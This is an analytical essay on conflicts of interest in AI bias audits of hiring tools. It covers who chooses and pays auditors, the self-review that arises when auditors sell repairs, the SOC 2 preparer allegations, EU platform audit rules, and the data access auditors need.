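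Repeat business also has advantages. An auditor who returns each year already understands the software and the data, and does not have to charge for learning them again. Duflo and colleagues accept that where this initial cost is high, assigning an auditor for several years may be better than drawing a new one annually. The threat of lawsuits also restrains auditors, at least where people who relied on a bad audit can sue.

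These forces work only if someone is likely to notice a bad audit. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. A lenient report is profitable for the auditor if

q × V > d × L

Leniency is profitable for the auditor when qV > dL, where V is the value of the client's future business, q is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing it, d is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose a client is worth $50,000 in future profit and is 30 percentage points more likely to leave after a critical report. A critical report then costs the auditor $15,000 on average. If the chance of exposure is 1 percent, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $1.5 million to make leniency unprofitable. If rechecks raise the chance to 20 percent, a loss above $75,000 is enough. Randomly assigning auditors reduces q to nearly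 zero, because the client can no longer punish the auditor by leaving.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the auditor deliberately weighs the consequences. Moore and colleagues doubt that distant, uncertain penalties can outweigh an immediate wish to please a client, especially for individual auditors who may hope to work for that client one day. A 1995 US law also reduced accounting firms' liability for fraud. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation and an internal standards group, but its leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron.

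Bias auditors face even weaker restraints, since New York's law does not fine them for bad work. The buyers who might reward a strict auditor, such as employers choosing software, can't easily tell a strict audit from a lenient one. Concern for reputation could restrain auditors more if researchers or regulators regularly checked published audits, but on current evidence it is not a good reason to trust an auditor.

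### Other paymasters have interests too

An auditor freed from the client's influence can still be influenced by others. Italy's randomly assigned auditors better served the national government's aims of reducing debt and raising more revenue. A mayor might reasonably say that the auditors now worked for the national government instead of the municipality. A regulator that pays for bias audits might likewise want them to find many violations to justify its budget, or few to show that its law is working.

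Insurers could also pay for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that they have strong financial reasons to measure risk accurately. This is true of risks that lead to claims, but an insurer loses nothing when a tool rejects people unfairly and none of them finds out, which is probably common in hiring. An insurer's auditors might therefore concentrate on the groups and jobs most likely to produce lawsuits.

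Charitable funders may have strong views about AI, and evaluators who depend on them may come to share those views. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to have no financial or ideological reason to prefer one finding over another, though they admit that ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Their scheme therefore would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures. The Gujarat bonus likewise rewarded accuracy rather than high readings.

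Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the company under test. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside testers of advanced AI need the developer's cooperation to access its next model, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. A bias auditor who relies on a vendor for data is in a similar position, whoever pays the fee.

### Nobody seems to have tested this on AI audits

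No study appears to have measured whether the choice or payment of an auditor changes the result of an AI audit. The two most detailed proposals of 2026 treat the question as open. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors as limited. Claims that client payment has corrupted bias audits therefore rely on analogy.

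The analogy with Gujarat is imperfect. Pollution auditors take their own readings at the plant, so they control whether the numbers they report are true. Bias auditors usually start from a file that the client has prepared, and can report a misleading ratio without doing anything wrong themselves. Random assignment would reduce their wish to please the client but would not improve the file. But bias auditors also have more discretion than someone reading a pollution meter. They may choose which data to pool, how to treat small groups and what to say about the result, which usually leaves more room for unconscious bias.

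Researchers cannot use New York's published audits to compare those paid for by vendors with those paid for by employers, as Short and colleagues compared factory audits by who paid, because employers do not have to disclose who paid. A fairly cheap experiment could help. Researchers could give many auditors the same raw hiring records, tell a random half that the vendor had hired them and the rest that a regulator had, and compare the ratios and conclusions. This would test for bias in judgement, but not for the fear of losing a real client.

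### Changing who chooses and who pays

Several arrangements already separate the two decisions, or would do so:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor |
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | A central fund |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Random assignment by software | The plant, at a fixed price |
| Review of a British financial firm by a "skilled person" | The regulator or the firm | The firm |
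| Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues | An independent fund administrator | Companies, through a compulsory levy |

The Gujarat system of 2015 would be the simplest model for New York. An employer would apply to DCWP for an audit, and DCWP would assign an auditor at random from a list. The employer would pay a fixed price and could no longer shop around for an auditor, and the auditor would have no reason to fear losing the client. The city would not need a new tax or a large fund.

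But random assignment would need a list of competent auditors and different prices for different jobs, since auditing one employer's résumé scorer takes less work than auditing a vendor's product across 50 clients. If the price were too low, auditors would skimp, as they did in Gujarat. Random assignment also wouldn't affect employers that decide their software is exempt and never apply.

### A levy on the industry

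Kalkar and colleagues don't want the company to control payment either. Their proposal concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law on designating IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026, but it does not require any company to hire one. The proposal covers much more than bias audits, including tests of advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but the paper gives screening job applicants as an example of a use that may need an IVO.

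Under the scheme, companies would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, with smaller firms paying less. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. The fund's administrator would reject inadequate plans and compare the cost of the rest, and could rotate work among qualified bidders. The audited company could object to an IVO only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay IVOs for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could block.

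The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues deals with most of the ways a client can influence an audit, but its weakest point is the bidding. Gujarat's reformers fixed the fee so that auditors could not compete by doing less work. Kalkar and colleagues bring back some price competition and rely on the administrator to notice when a low-priced plan includes too little work. That may be unavoidable for complicated AI systems, because no single price would suit them all, but it requires an expert administrator. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a levy would expand the market for the kind of work they advocate.

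The precedents for funding independent oversight with companies' money are only partly encouraging. Listed US companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. This is a closer precedent, although the reviewer is a public agency rather than a commercial auditor. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

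A levy to fund bias audits would be hard to collect from employers, since nobody knows which of them use covered tools. Vendors would be easier to find and charge.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious. It deals with safety and security at the companies that build the most advanced AI, and barely concerns bias in hiring. It lists levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers as possible ways to fund audits, but recommends none of them until there is more research. This is a reasonable position on who should pay, given how little anyone has measured. It is a less convincing reason to let companies choose their auditors, and the paper itself proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable ones.

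### Disclosure and public audits

The least disruptive reform would be to publish the auditor's name, the payer, the fee and the main terms of the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships. Experience with financial audits suggests that disclosure would help only modestly. After the hearings of 2000, US regulators made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, but the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom still followed. Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest describes many shortcomings of disclosure as a remedy. An applicant who learns that a vendor paid $20,000 for an audit still cannot tell whether the impact ratio is right, or how much to discount it.

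Disclosure would be more useful to researchers and regulators than to applicants. If every audit summary named the payer, they could test whether audits that vendors paid for show better results than audits that employers paid for. If employers also had to list every audit they had commissioned, including unfinished ones, they would find it harder to keep commissioning audits until they got a good result.

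A public body could instead do the audits itself. Companies would then neither choose nor pay their auditors, but this would not guarantee careful work. DCWP earned nothing from the companies whose audits it reviewed, yet it missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found. Public agencies also have tight budgets, and Kalkar and colleagues warn about salary caps and changes of political direction.

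Public staff could more realistically recheck a sample of commercial audits. A fifth of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected would be about nine. To be of much use, a recheck would have to start from the employer's original hiring records, because repeating the calculations on the auditor's file would catch arithmetic errors but not data selected to produce a favorable result. DCWP could do this while companies continued to choose and pay their auditors, and those auditors would have reason to expect that their work might be checked.

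## Can a firm audit a system and also sell the repair?

Assigning auditors at random would stop clients from shopping around, but an assigned auditor could still sell the client other services. Suppose a firm audits the retailer's résumé scorer, finds an impact ratio of 0.72 for women, and traces the gap to a penalty for breaks in employment. The vendor pays the firm to remove the penalty and retrain the model. A year later, the same firm audits the revised tool. If the ratio is still low, the firm must tell its client that the repair it sold had failed.

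This conflict is called self-review, and it differs from the wish to keep a client. A central fund could pay for the second audit and a regulator could choose the auditor, but the firm would still be judging its own repair. Some side businesses create both conflicts, and others only the wish to keep the client:

| What the auditor also sells | Does it judge its own work? | Does it have other income to protect? |
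|---|---|---|
| Advice on changing the tool before the audit | Yes | Yes |
| Help with organising the hiring records | Yes, when it assesses the data | Yes |
| Repairs after the audit | Yes, at the next audit | Yes |
| Software that monitors the tool all year | Yes, if the audit relies on the software | Yes |
| Staff training on employment law | Usually not | Yes |
| Unrelated consulting, won through a cheap audit | No | Yes, or it hopes to |

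A firm that audits a system and also supplies its monitoring software can end up reviewing its own work without anyone noticing. If the software wrongly drops applicants whose files lack a date, and the auditor takes the yearly figures from it, the audit will repeat the error. An outside auditor who started from the original records would be more likely to catch it.

### When an auditor profits from finding faults

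A firm that sells repairs may also want to find faults, including ones that don't exist. Whether it gains more from a critical report or a lenient one depends on its business. A critical report is the more profitable choice if

r × R > q × V

Here r is the chance that a client with a bad result buys the repair, and R is the profit on it. As before, q is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the value of the client's future business. In the earlier example, a critical report cost the auditor $15,000 on average. If the profit on a repair is $60,000, the firm gains from finding faults when more than one in four clients with a bad result buy the repair.

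Auditors can easily exaggerate bias because an unbiased tool can produce a low ratio by chance. An auditor could present such a result as a defect and sell a repair that does nothing. For the group of 20 in the earlier example, the next year's ratio would have about an 87 percent chance of being 0.8 or higher, so the repair would probably seem to have worked. An auditor who sees ratios rise after most repairs may sincerely believe the repairs work.

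A firm that audits a system and also sells the repair has an incentive to find faults and an incentive to report favourably. It can satisfy both by finding faults in a private review, selling the repair, and then publishing a favourable audit. If the repair worked, applicants are better off, but readers of the published audit cannot tell whether it did because only the firm that sold it has checked.

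### What bias auditors sell

BABL AI audits and certifies AI systems, consults on responsible AI and teaches online courses, according to an article on its website, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025). The article praises a bill that would set standards for auditors' impartiality, but it does not explain how BABL AI keeps its own consulting apart from its audits.

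DCI Consulting Group also mixes advice and sales, but to a lesser degree. In a blog post on the state's audit of DCWP, DCI's Timko and Schmidt tell employers to expect tougher enforcement and then invite them to contact DCI about their audit needs. This general advice does not create self-review, because DCI would not later be judging a system it had changed. The post describes no rules on what DCI may sell to a company it audits.

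Either firm may have safeguards in its contracts or internal policies that it hasn't published. An employer comparing auditors would have to ask about them, which an applicant reading a published audit has no way to do. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, several firms described both advising and auditing, which suggests that the combination is common enough to need a public explanation.

### A compliance firm accused of arranging its clients' passes

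The market for data-security reports suggests where this can lead. Software companies often need a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant assesses their controls over customers' data. Dozens of technology firms now sell software that prepares companies for the assessment, but most are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes how some of these vendors built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to complete the work.

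In March 2026 an anonymous author, presenting themselves as an employee of a former client, accused one of these preparers, Delve, of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company generated the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then approved them. DeepDelver also claims that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms over the previous six months, and that clients could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors.

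Delve denies faking reports. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it argues that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients may bring their own auditor, and that the minutes were templates for clients to edit. It attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks. In early April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, alleged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen company data. He also admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and said it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting all automation that touched audit work. By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

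The similarity of the leaked reports does not settle the dispute, because companies that use the same template and standard controls will produce similar text. Identical tests and conclusions would be more damaging, because the auditor is supposed to design the tests for each client. By Delve's own account, clients edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls, which is a little awkward. The draft might contain only the client's description of its systems, which would be harmless.

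Even on Delve's version of events, the arrangement puts pressure on auditors. Suppose an accounting firm earns $5,000 from each SOC 2 client, and a preparer sends it 100 clients a year. If the firm fails one of them and the preparer stops sending referrals, the firm loses $500,000 in yearly income instead of $5,000. The firm therefore has more reason to please the preparer than any single client, even if the preparer isn't named in the audit contract. Delve's offer of free re-audits did not remove this problem, because Delve itself proposed to connect clients with the new auditor, although it also promised that clients could see its communications with auditors.

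New York's rules for bias audits do not clearly address whether an auditor may have a financial interest in a firm that only prepares companies for audits. They bar a financial interest in the vendor or in an employer that uses the tool, but the preparation firm is neither. A regulator would have to rely on the general requirement that the auditor be capable of impartial judgement.

Accountants have more detailed guidance. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence:

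- The auditor gets a large share of its clients from one preparer, or deals exclusively with it.
- The preparer sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee.
- The preparer imposes a fixed deadline, whatever the auditor finds.
- The preparer may watch the audit or sit in on discussions with the client.
- The auditor has to pay the preparer for access to evidence.

If no safeguard can reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level, the auditor should turn down the work. The guidance also warns against promising a "100% pass rate".

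Some firms openly combine the services. *Thoropass*, a promotional profile from YesPress, describes a company that sells compliance software and has its own accounting practice carry out the audits, assigning the auditor on the first day. The company covers more than 30 standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The profile reports audits up to 60 percent faster and presents the auditor's early involvement as an advantage. The client probably does benefit, because it learns sooner which evidence the auditor will reject. But if the audit relies on evidence that Thoropass's software collected, one part of the company is checking the product of another.

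### What financial auditing teaches

Enron is the standard warning about auditors who also consult. In 2000 the company paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The Powers report (2002), by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on how Enron treated those partnerships, a clear case of self-review.

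It is harder to say that the consulting caused the bad audit. Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year for the audit alone, so Andersen had a strong reason to please Enron even without other work. Congress still acted on both conflicts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed US company from selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. Most of these would have the auditor checking its own work. The auditor can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.

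To keep auditors from reviewing their own work, the European Union bans them from selling a similar list of services to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. It also reduces auditors' dependence on these clients by capping fees for the services it allows. Under Regulation 537/2014, these fees may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. An auditor that earned an average of €1 million a year from a company's audit can sell that company at most €700,000 of other work in a year.

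Researchers disagree about whether fees for other services make financial audits worse. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared US companies using newly disclosed auditor fees. Companies that bought relatively more nonaudit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat earnings forecasts. They also had larger "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that a statistical model cannot explain and that may reflect manipulation.

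*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) showed that the link between larger consulting fees and auditors' tolerance of manipulation depended on the method used to measure it. Large unexplained accruals had been treated as a sign of manipulation, but unusually good or bad business performance can also produce them. After adjusting for performance, the paper found no systematic evidence of the link.

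Another approach is to look at what auditors did when honesty could hurt them. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined financially distressed companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the business might not survive. Auditors who received larger fees for other services were no less likely to give the warning. These auditors may have stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which are smaller risks for bias auditors.

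*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), is the study closest to the question of self-review. It uses unpublished fee data from the years before the ban to compare companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Later corrections were not significantly linked to the auditor designing a client's financial systems or doing its internal auditing, the services that worry regulators most. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned about the business from the tax work. Higher fees for unspecified other services were linked to more corrections.

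These findings weaken the claim that any second service corrupts an audit. They don't show that self-review is harmless, because companies chose which services to buy and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Companies also correct their accounts only after someone discovers an error, so a lenient audit that left an error hidden would count as a good one. Financial auditors judge accounts against detailed standards, while bias auditors have more freedom in choosing data and interpreting results, so the same conflict could affect bias audits more.

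### Europe's rule for large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a similar separation in audits of algorithmic systems, though not specifically in bias audits. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates.

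The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest with the company and its affiliates. In particular, it must meet three conditions:

- It has sold them no other services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and commits to selling none in the 12 months after it.
- It has not audited them under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.

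The auditor may not sell related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after an audit. With yearly audits, a firm that keeps the job therefore has practically no chance to sell them. The commitment not to sell these services in the following year also makes it harder to use a critical audit to sell a repair, or a cheap audit to win related consulting.

The rule still leaves some room for both conflicts. A firm can design a platform's system for assessing risks, wait a little over a year, and then audit it. The firm can also keep selling services unrelated to the audit, such as tax advice, unless these create a conflict under the general rule. Counter Extremism Project (2021) proposed rotating auditors, separating auditing from consulting, and paying auditors from an industry-wide fund. The final Act includes forms of rotation and separation, but each platform still pays its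 own auditor.

Under the Act, auditors whose opinion is not "positive" must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Within a month, the platform must explain how it will carry out the measures, or justify not doing so and set out any alternative. An auditor that returns the next year may have to judge measures it recommended, which is a mild form of self-review. This differs from selling the repair because the platform decides on the measures and carries them out, and the auditor earns nothing extra from them.

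Separating audits from repairs does not make the auditor fully independent, because the client keeps other kinds of influence. According to Deloitte's analysis of the detailed audit rules, the final version removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's benchmarks for compliance with their own. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can still comment on it. On its sales page, *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, Grant Thornton promises "assurance that makes each audit cycle easier". This may appeal to platforms, but an easy audit is of no particular value to the people who rely on the result.

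### The case for letting one firm do both

A firm that has just audited a hiring tool knows where the data come from, which groups have low ratios, and perhaps which inputs cause them. A new consultant would have to learn this at the client's expense while the faulty tool stays in use. If the auditor can start the repair the next day, fewer applicants are affected. The tax result in the study by Kinney and colleagues suggests that advisory work can also make the auditor better informed.

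This is a better argument for letting auditors explain faults in detail than for letting them audit their own repairs. If the auditor's report identifies the input that causes the gap and includes the calculations, another firm can often start the repair from there. If the software is so complicated that a handover would take months, the original auditor could do the repair and a different firm could do the next audit.

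Supporters also point out that few firms have the necessary skills. But a ban on auditing and repairing for the same client rules out only the firm that the vendor hired for the repair. If a vendor hires one of the 11 auditors in Gerchick's collection to repair its tool, the other ten can still audit it, and the first firm can audit other vendors' tools, so the total amount of work stays the same. Some of the ten may lack the right expertise. Two firms that regularly audit each other's repairs might also go easy on each other, so a regulator would need to watch for such pairs.

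Several firms can also share an audit that none of them could do alone. The European Commission's rules for platform audits allow a company to hire several auditors or a consortium, for example to get specialists in algorithms and in fundamental rights. Auditors may also subcontract. The members can combine their expertise, but each must be independent. A bias auditor without an engineer could use one from a firm that has not worked on the tool.

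A rule that made every firm choose between auditing and advising would have a bigger downside. If preparation work generally pays better than audits, as two of Groves's interviewees said, many firms that can do both would give up auditing, which might leave it to the least experienced firms.

### Bans, waiting periods, separate teams and disclosure

Banning firms from selling repairs to the clients they audit is the most direct remedy for self-review, but the ban has to define the prohibited work carefully. If it covers every suggestion, auditors will be afraid to explain what went wrong. A workable rule would let the auditor identify the cause of a gap and describe possible repairs, but not choose the repair, write the code or prepare the evidence for the next audit. New York already bars anyone who helped develop a tool from auditing it. DCWP could state that paid work on a repair counts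 as development, which would settle whether a consultant who recommends a change can then audit the result.

Waiting periods are better at reducing an auditor's incentive to win future work than at preventing it from reviewing its past work. If an auditor can't sell related services for a year, a lenient audit is less useful for winning a contract. But the wait does little to prevent self-review if the auditor's own code is still running when the year ends. New York's exclusion has no time limit, so it is stricter than the European rule on this point, though it doesn't restrict what an auditor may sell after the audit. The two approaches could be combined by barring a firm from auditing its own changes for as long as they remain in the tool, and from selling other related services for 12 months before and after an audit.

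Job moves between auditors and vendors need a similar rule, because an auditor negotiating for a job with the vendor has much the same reason to be lenient as a firm hoping for a repair contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow version, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. New York forbids an employment relationship only during the bias audit.

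Using separate teams for the audit and the repair is cheaper for a firm than leaving one job to another firm, but it gives less protection. An auditor may find it easier to criticise a repair made by a colleague in another office, and the audit team can start with fresh assumptions. But the firm still loses money and reputation if the repair turns out to be worthless, and senior partners can overrule the audit team. A firm could reasonably use separate teams when it has advised the client on a different product, but they are a poor substitute for another firm when the repair is to the tool under audit.

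Disclosure could at least show which audits need a closer look. The published summary should list every service the auditor sold to the employer or the vendor in the past year, and any referral payments. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountants' code may require a firm that pays or receives a referral fee to tell its client in writing. That notice helps the client but not the applicants or regulators who rely on the report. Disclosure on the day of the audit would also miss a repair contract signed a month later, so the auditor would need to update the list or promise not to sign such a contract.

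Someone also has to look for signs that these rules have failed. The accounting profession now tells reviewers of SOC 2 auditors that a single client file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who suspect a problem, such as an unreasonably fast audit, should select several reports, often about five, and check whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. DCWP could compare a bias auditor's reports this way, after setting aside those that lawfully share one analysis. It could also check whether clients that bought repairs from the auditor got better results than clients that did not. A large difference could mean that the repairs worked, so DCWP would then need another firm to test some of the repaired tools.

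## What must an auditor be able to see, test and publish?

An auditor with no repairs to sell and no client to please can still reach the wrong answer if the evidence is too thin. Bias auditors mostly work with what the company gives them, and each kind of access supports different claims:

| What the auditor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | The ratios follow from the published counts | The counts are complete and come from real use |
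| Queries, meaning applications the auditor invents and submits | Changing only the name on a résumé changes its score | Real men and women advance at similar rates |
| Records of individual applicants | The tool advanced women at 0.78 times the rate for men last year | A revised version will do the same |
| The model and its training data | The model penalises career breaks | Employers follow the model's scores |
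| Documents and staff | The vendor has a procedure for testing models | The procedure works, or staff always follow it |

Suppose the retailer's tool rejects everyone who has taken a career break of more than a year and advances half of the other applicants. If 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have taken such a break, the tool advances 35 percent of women and 45 percent of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. An auditor who submits pairs of résumés that differ only in the first name will find no difference, because the tool ignores names. An auditor with access to the applicants' records and the model could find both the gap and the rule that causes it.

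Training data alone cannot show whether a system is biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that models built from the same data may differ in accuracy and fairness. A shortage of women in the data is therefore a reason to look for bias, but not proof of it. An outline of the system without its learned settings cannot prove bias either, though it can show the auditor at which steps applicants drop out.

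Records can also mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the tool picks people who would do the job well, because job performance might be measured by a manager's rating, which may itself be biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes Sariola and colleagues' analysis of data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Some models looked unbiased by the usual measures, but a gap of 10 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected for bias in the test data's labels.

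### Are queries enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which lets them choose the inputs but see only the outputs. "White-box" access also lets them inspect the system's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access gives them documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

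Casper and colleagues mainly argue that an AI system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications and finds no failures can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That could still mean about 300 failures among 100,000 applicants, and even this limit holds only if the test applications resemble real ones. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its reasoning is still biased, and that auditors learn little from queries about which component is at fault.

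Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, disagreed in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her firm uses all the historical data it can get, so it can see how a system treated real people without inventing inputs. She thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause to whoever is paid to fix it. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind how it reasons.

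The two sides mean different things by "black box". Casper and colleagues mean querying the system, while O'Neil mostly means examining records of past outcomes. O'Neil is right about impact ratios, because they can be calculated directly from complete records and inspecting the model would not make them more accurate. Her approach works less well when a vendor has just changed the tool, since the new version has no records yet. It also doesn't help much with the last step of a disparate-impact claim, which is to determine whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm, because that requires knowing what the tool relies on.

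Casper and colleagues wrote largely about general-purpose models, and several of their white-box methods search for hidden dangerous abilities that a résumé scorer is unlikely to have. But one of their ideas applies to hiring. An auditor could test whether an applicant's sex can be predicted from the values the model computes internally. If several good attempts fail, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't depend on sex than a test with a few hundred pairs of résumés would be.

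Later proposals mostly treat queries as a starting point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls them the minimum for a meaningful audit and proposes adding other access depending on what the auditor has to prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word at higher levels. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, but tensions over publishing the findings soon followed.

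Kalkar and colleagues also point out that developers hold only part of the evidence. The organisation using a tool has the complaints, the operating logs and records of how staff respond to the tool's output. For a hiring audit, this information can matter more than how the model works, because whether a score of 70 rules out a candidate depends on the cut-off the employer sets.

### Who knows an applicant's race and sex?

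An auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio without data on applicants' race or sex. US employers often ask for this on a voluntary form kept separate from the application, and the vendor may never receive the answers. Some vendors ask applicants directly. Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, told its auditors that over 75 percent of players completed its optional survey. Yet when Bommasani and colleagues later studied applications screened by pymetrics, about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race. The two figures may cover different people, but an auditor should not assume that a vendor's overall response rate holds for the records under audit.

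Applicants may not disclose their demographic group because they fear the answer will count against them, suspect recruiters will see it, or find that no category fits. Their willingness to answer also seems to depend on who asks. Pymetrics compared its own survey with data from four clients, covering about 40,000 people, and found that people were more willing to reveal their group to pymetrics than to the employer. The pattern was similar across groups, which the auditors found reassuring but not conclusive.

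Auditors have almost no data to analyse for some characteristics. When ORCAA audited the vendor HireVue, it noted that employers often do not collect data on disability or religion during applications, and that these characteristics are hard to infer.

### Estimating the missing groups

Auditors can estimate race from other information. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census figures. For two groups, A and B, the calculation is

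odds of A = (share of people with the surname who are A ÷ share who are B) × (chance that an A lives in the area ÷ chance that a B does)

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in her area. The odds that she is Black are (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 4, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73 percent. The method assumes that within each group, surname and place of residence are unrelated.

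Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a real gap. If a tool advances 30 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75. If the two groups are the same size and the auditor assigns a random fifth of each to the other, the apparent rates become 32 and 38 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.84. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If Black applicants in mostly white areas advance more often than other Black applicants, and the method labels many of those in mostly white areas as white, the Black selection rate will look too low.

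*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York's rules prohibit inferred or imputed demographic data in bias audits. This avoids mislabelling people, but it leaves those who didn't report their demographics out of the impact ratios, which can make the ratios just as misleading. An auditor could separately publish ratios based on inferred race, after checking the inference method on applicants who stated their race. That check is imperfect because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

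### What privacy law permits

US federal law generally lets employers collect race and sex to monitor their hiring, as long as they keep the information out of the decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. It bans processing data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse. Estimating race doesn't necessarily avoid the ban, since the EU's highest court held in 2022 that it can also cover information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

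The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must limit access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Because the exception applies to providers, an outside auditor would need to work on the provider's behalf or find another legal basis. UK data protection law is more permissive and expressly allows organisations to process some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity.

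### Two early audits compared

Two audits from 2020 show how much the terms of access matter. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career candidates, which scored recorded interview answers and games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe a Northeastern University team's audit of pymetrics. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* finds the pymetrics audit much more thorough than the HireVue one.

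| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of its ready-made tests | Whether its code applied the four-fifths rule before a model's release |
| Access | Documents, staff and outside groups | Documents, staff, source code and data |
| Payment | HireVue hired ORCAA, whose report gives no fee | A grant of $104,465 to the university |
| Publication | HireVue released the report under a non-disclosure agreement | The auditors could publish any result, but not code, data or manuals |

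ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and agreed a list of improvements. It concluded that the tests "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. But according to Brookings, ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or evaluate its models directly. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which improvements the company had completed.

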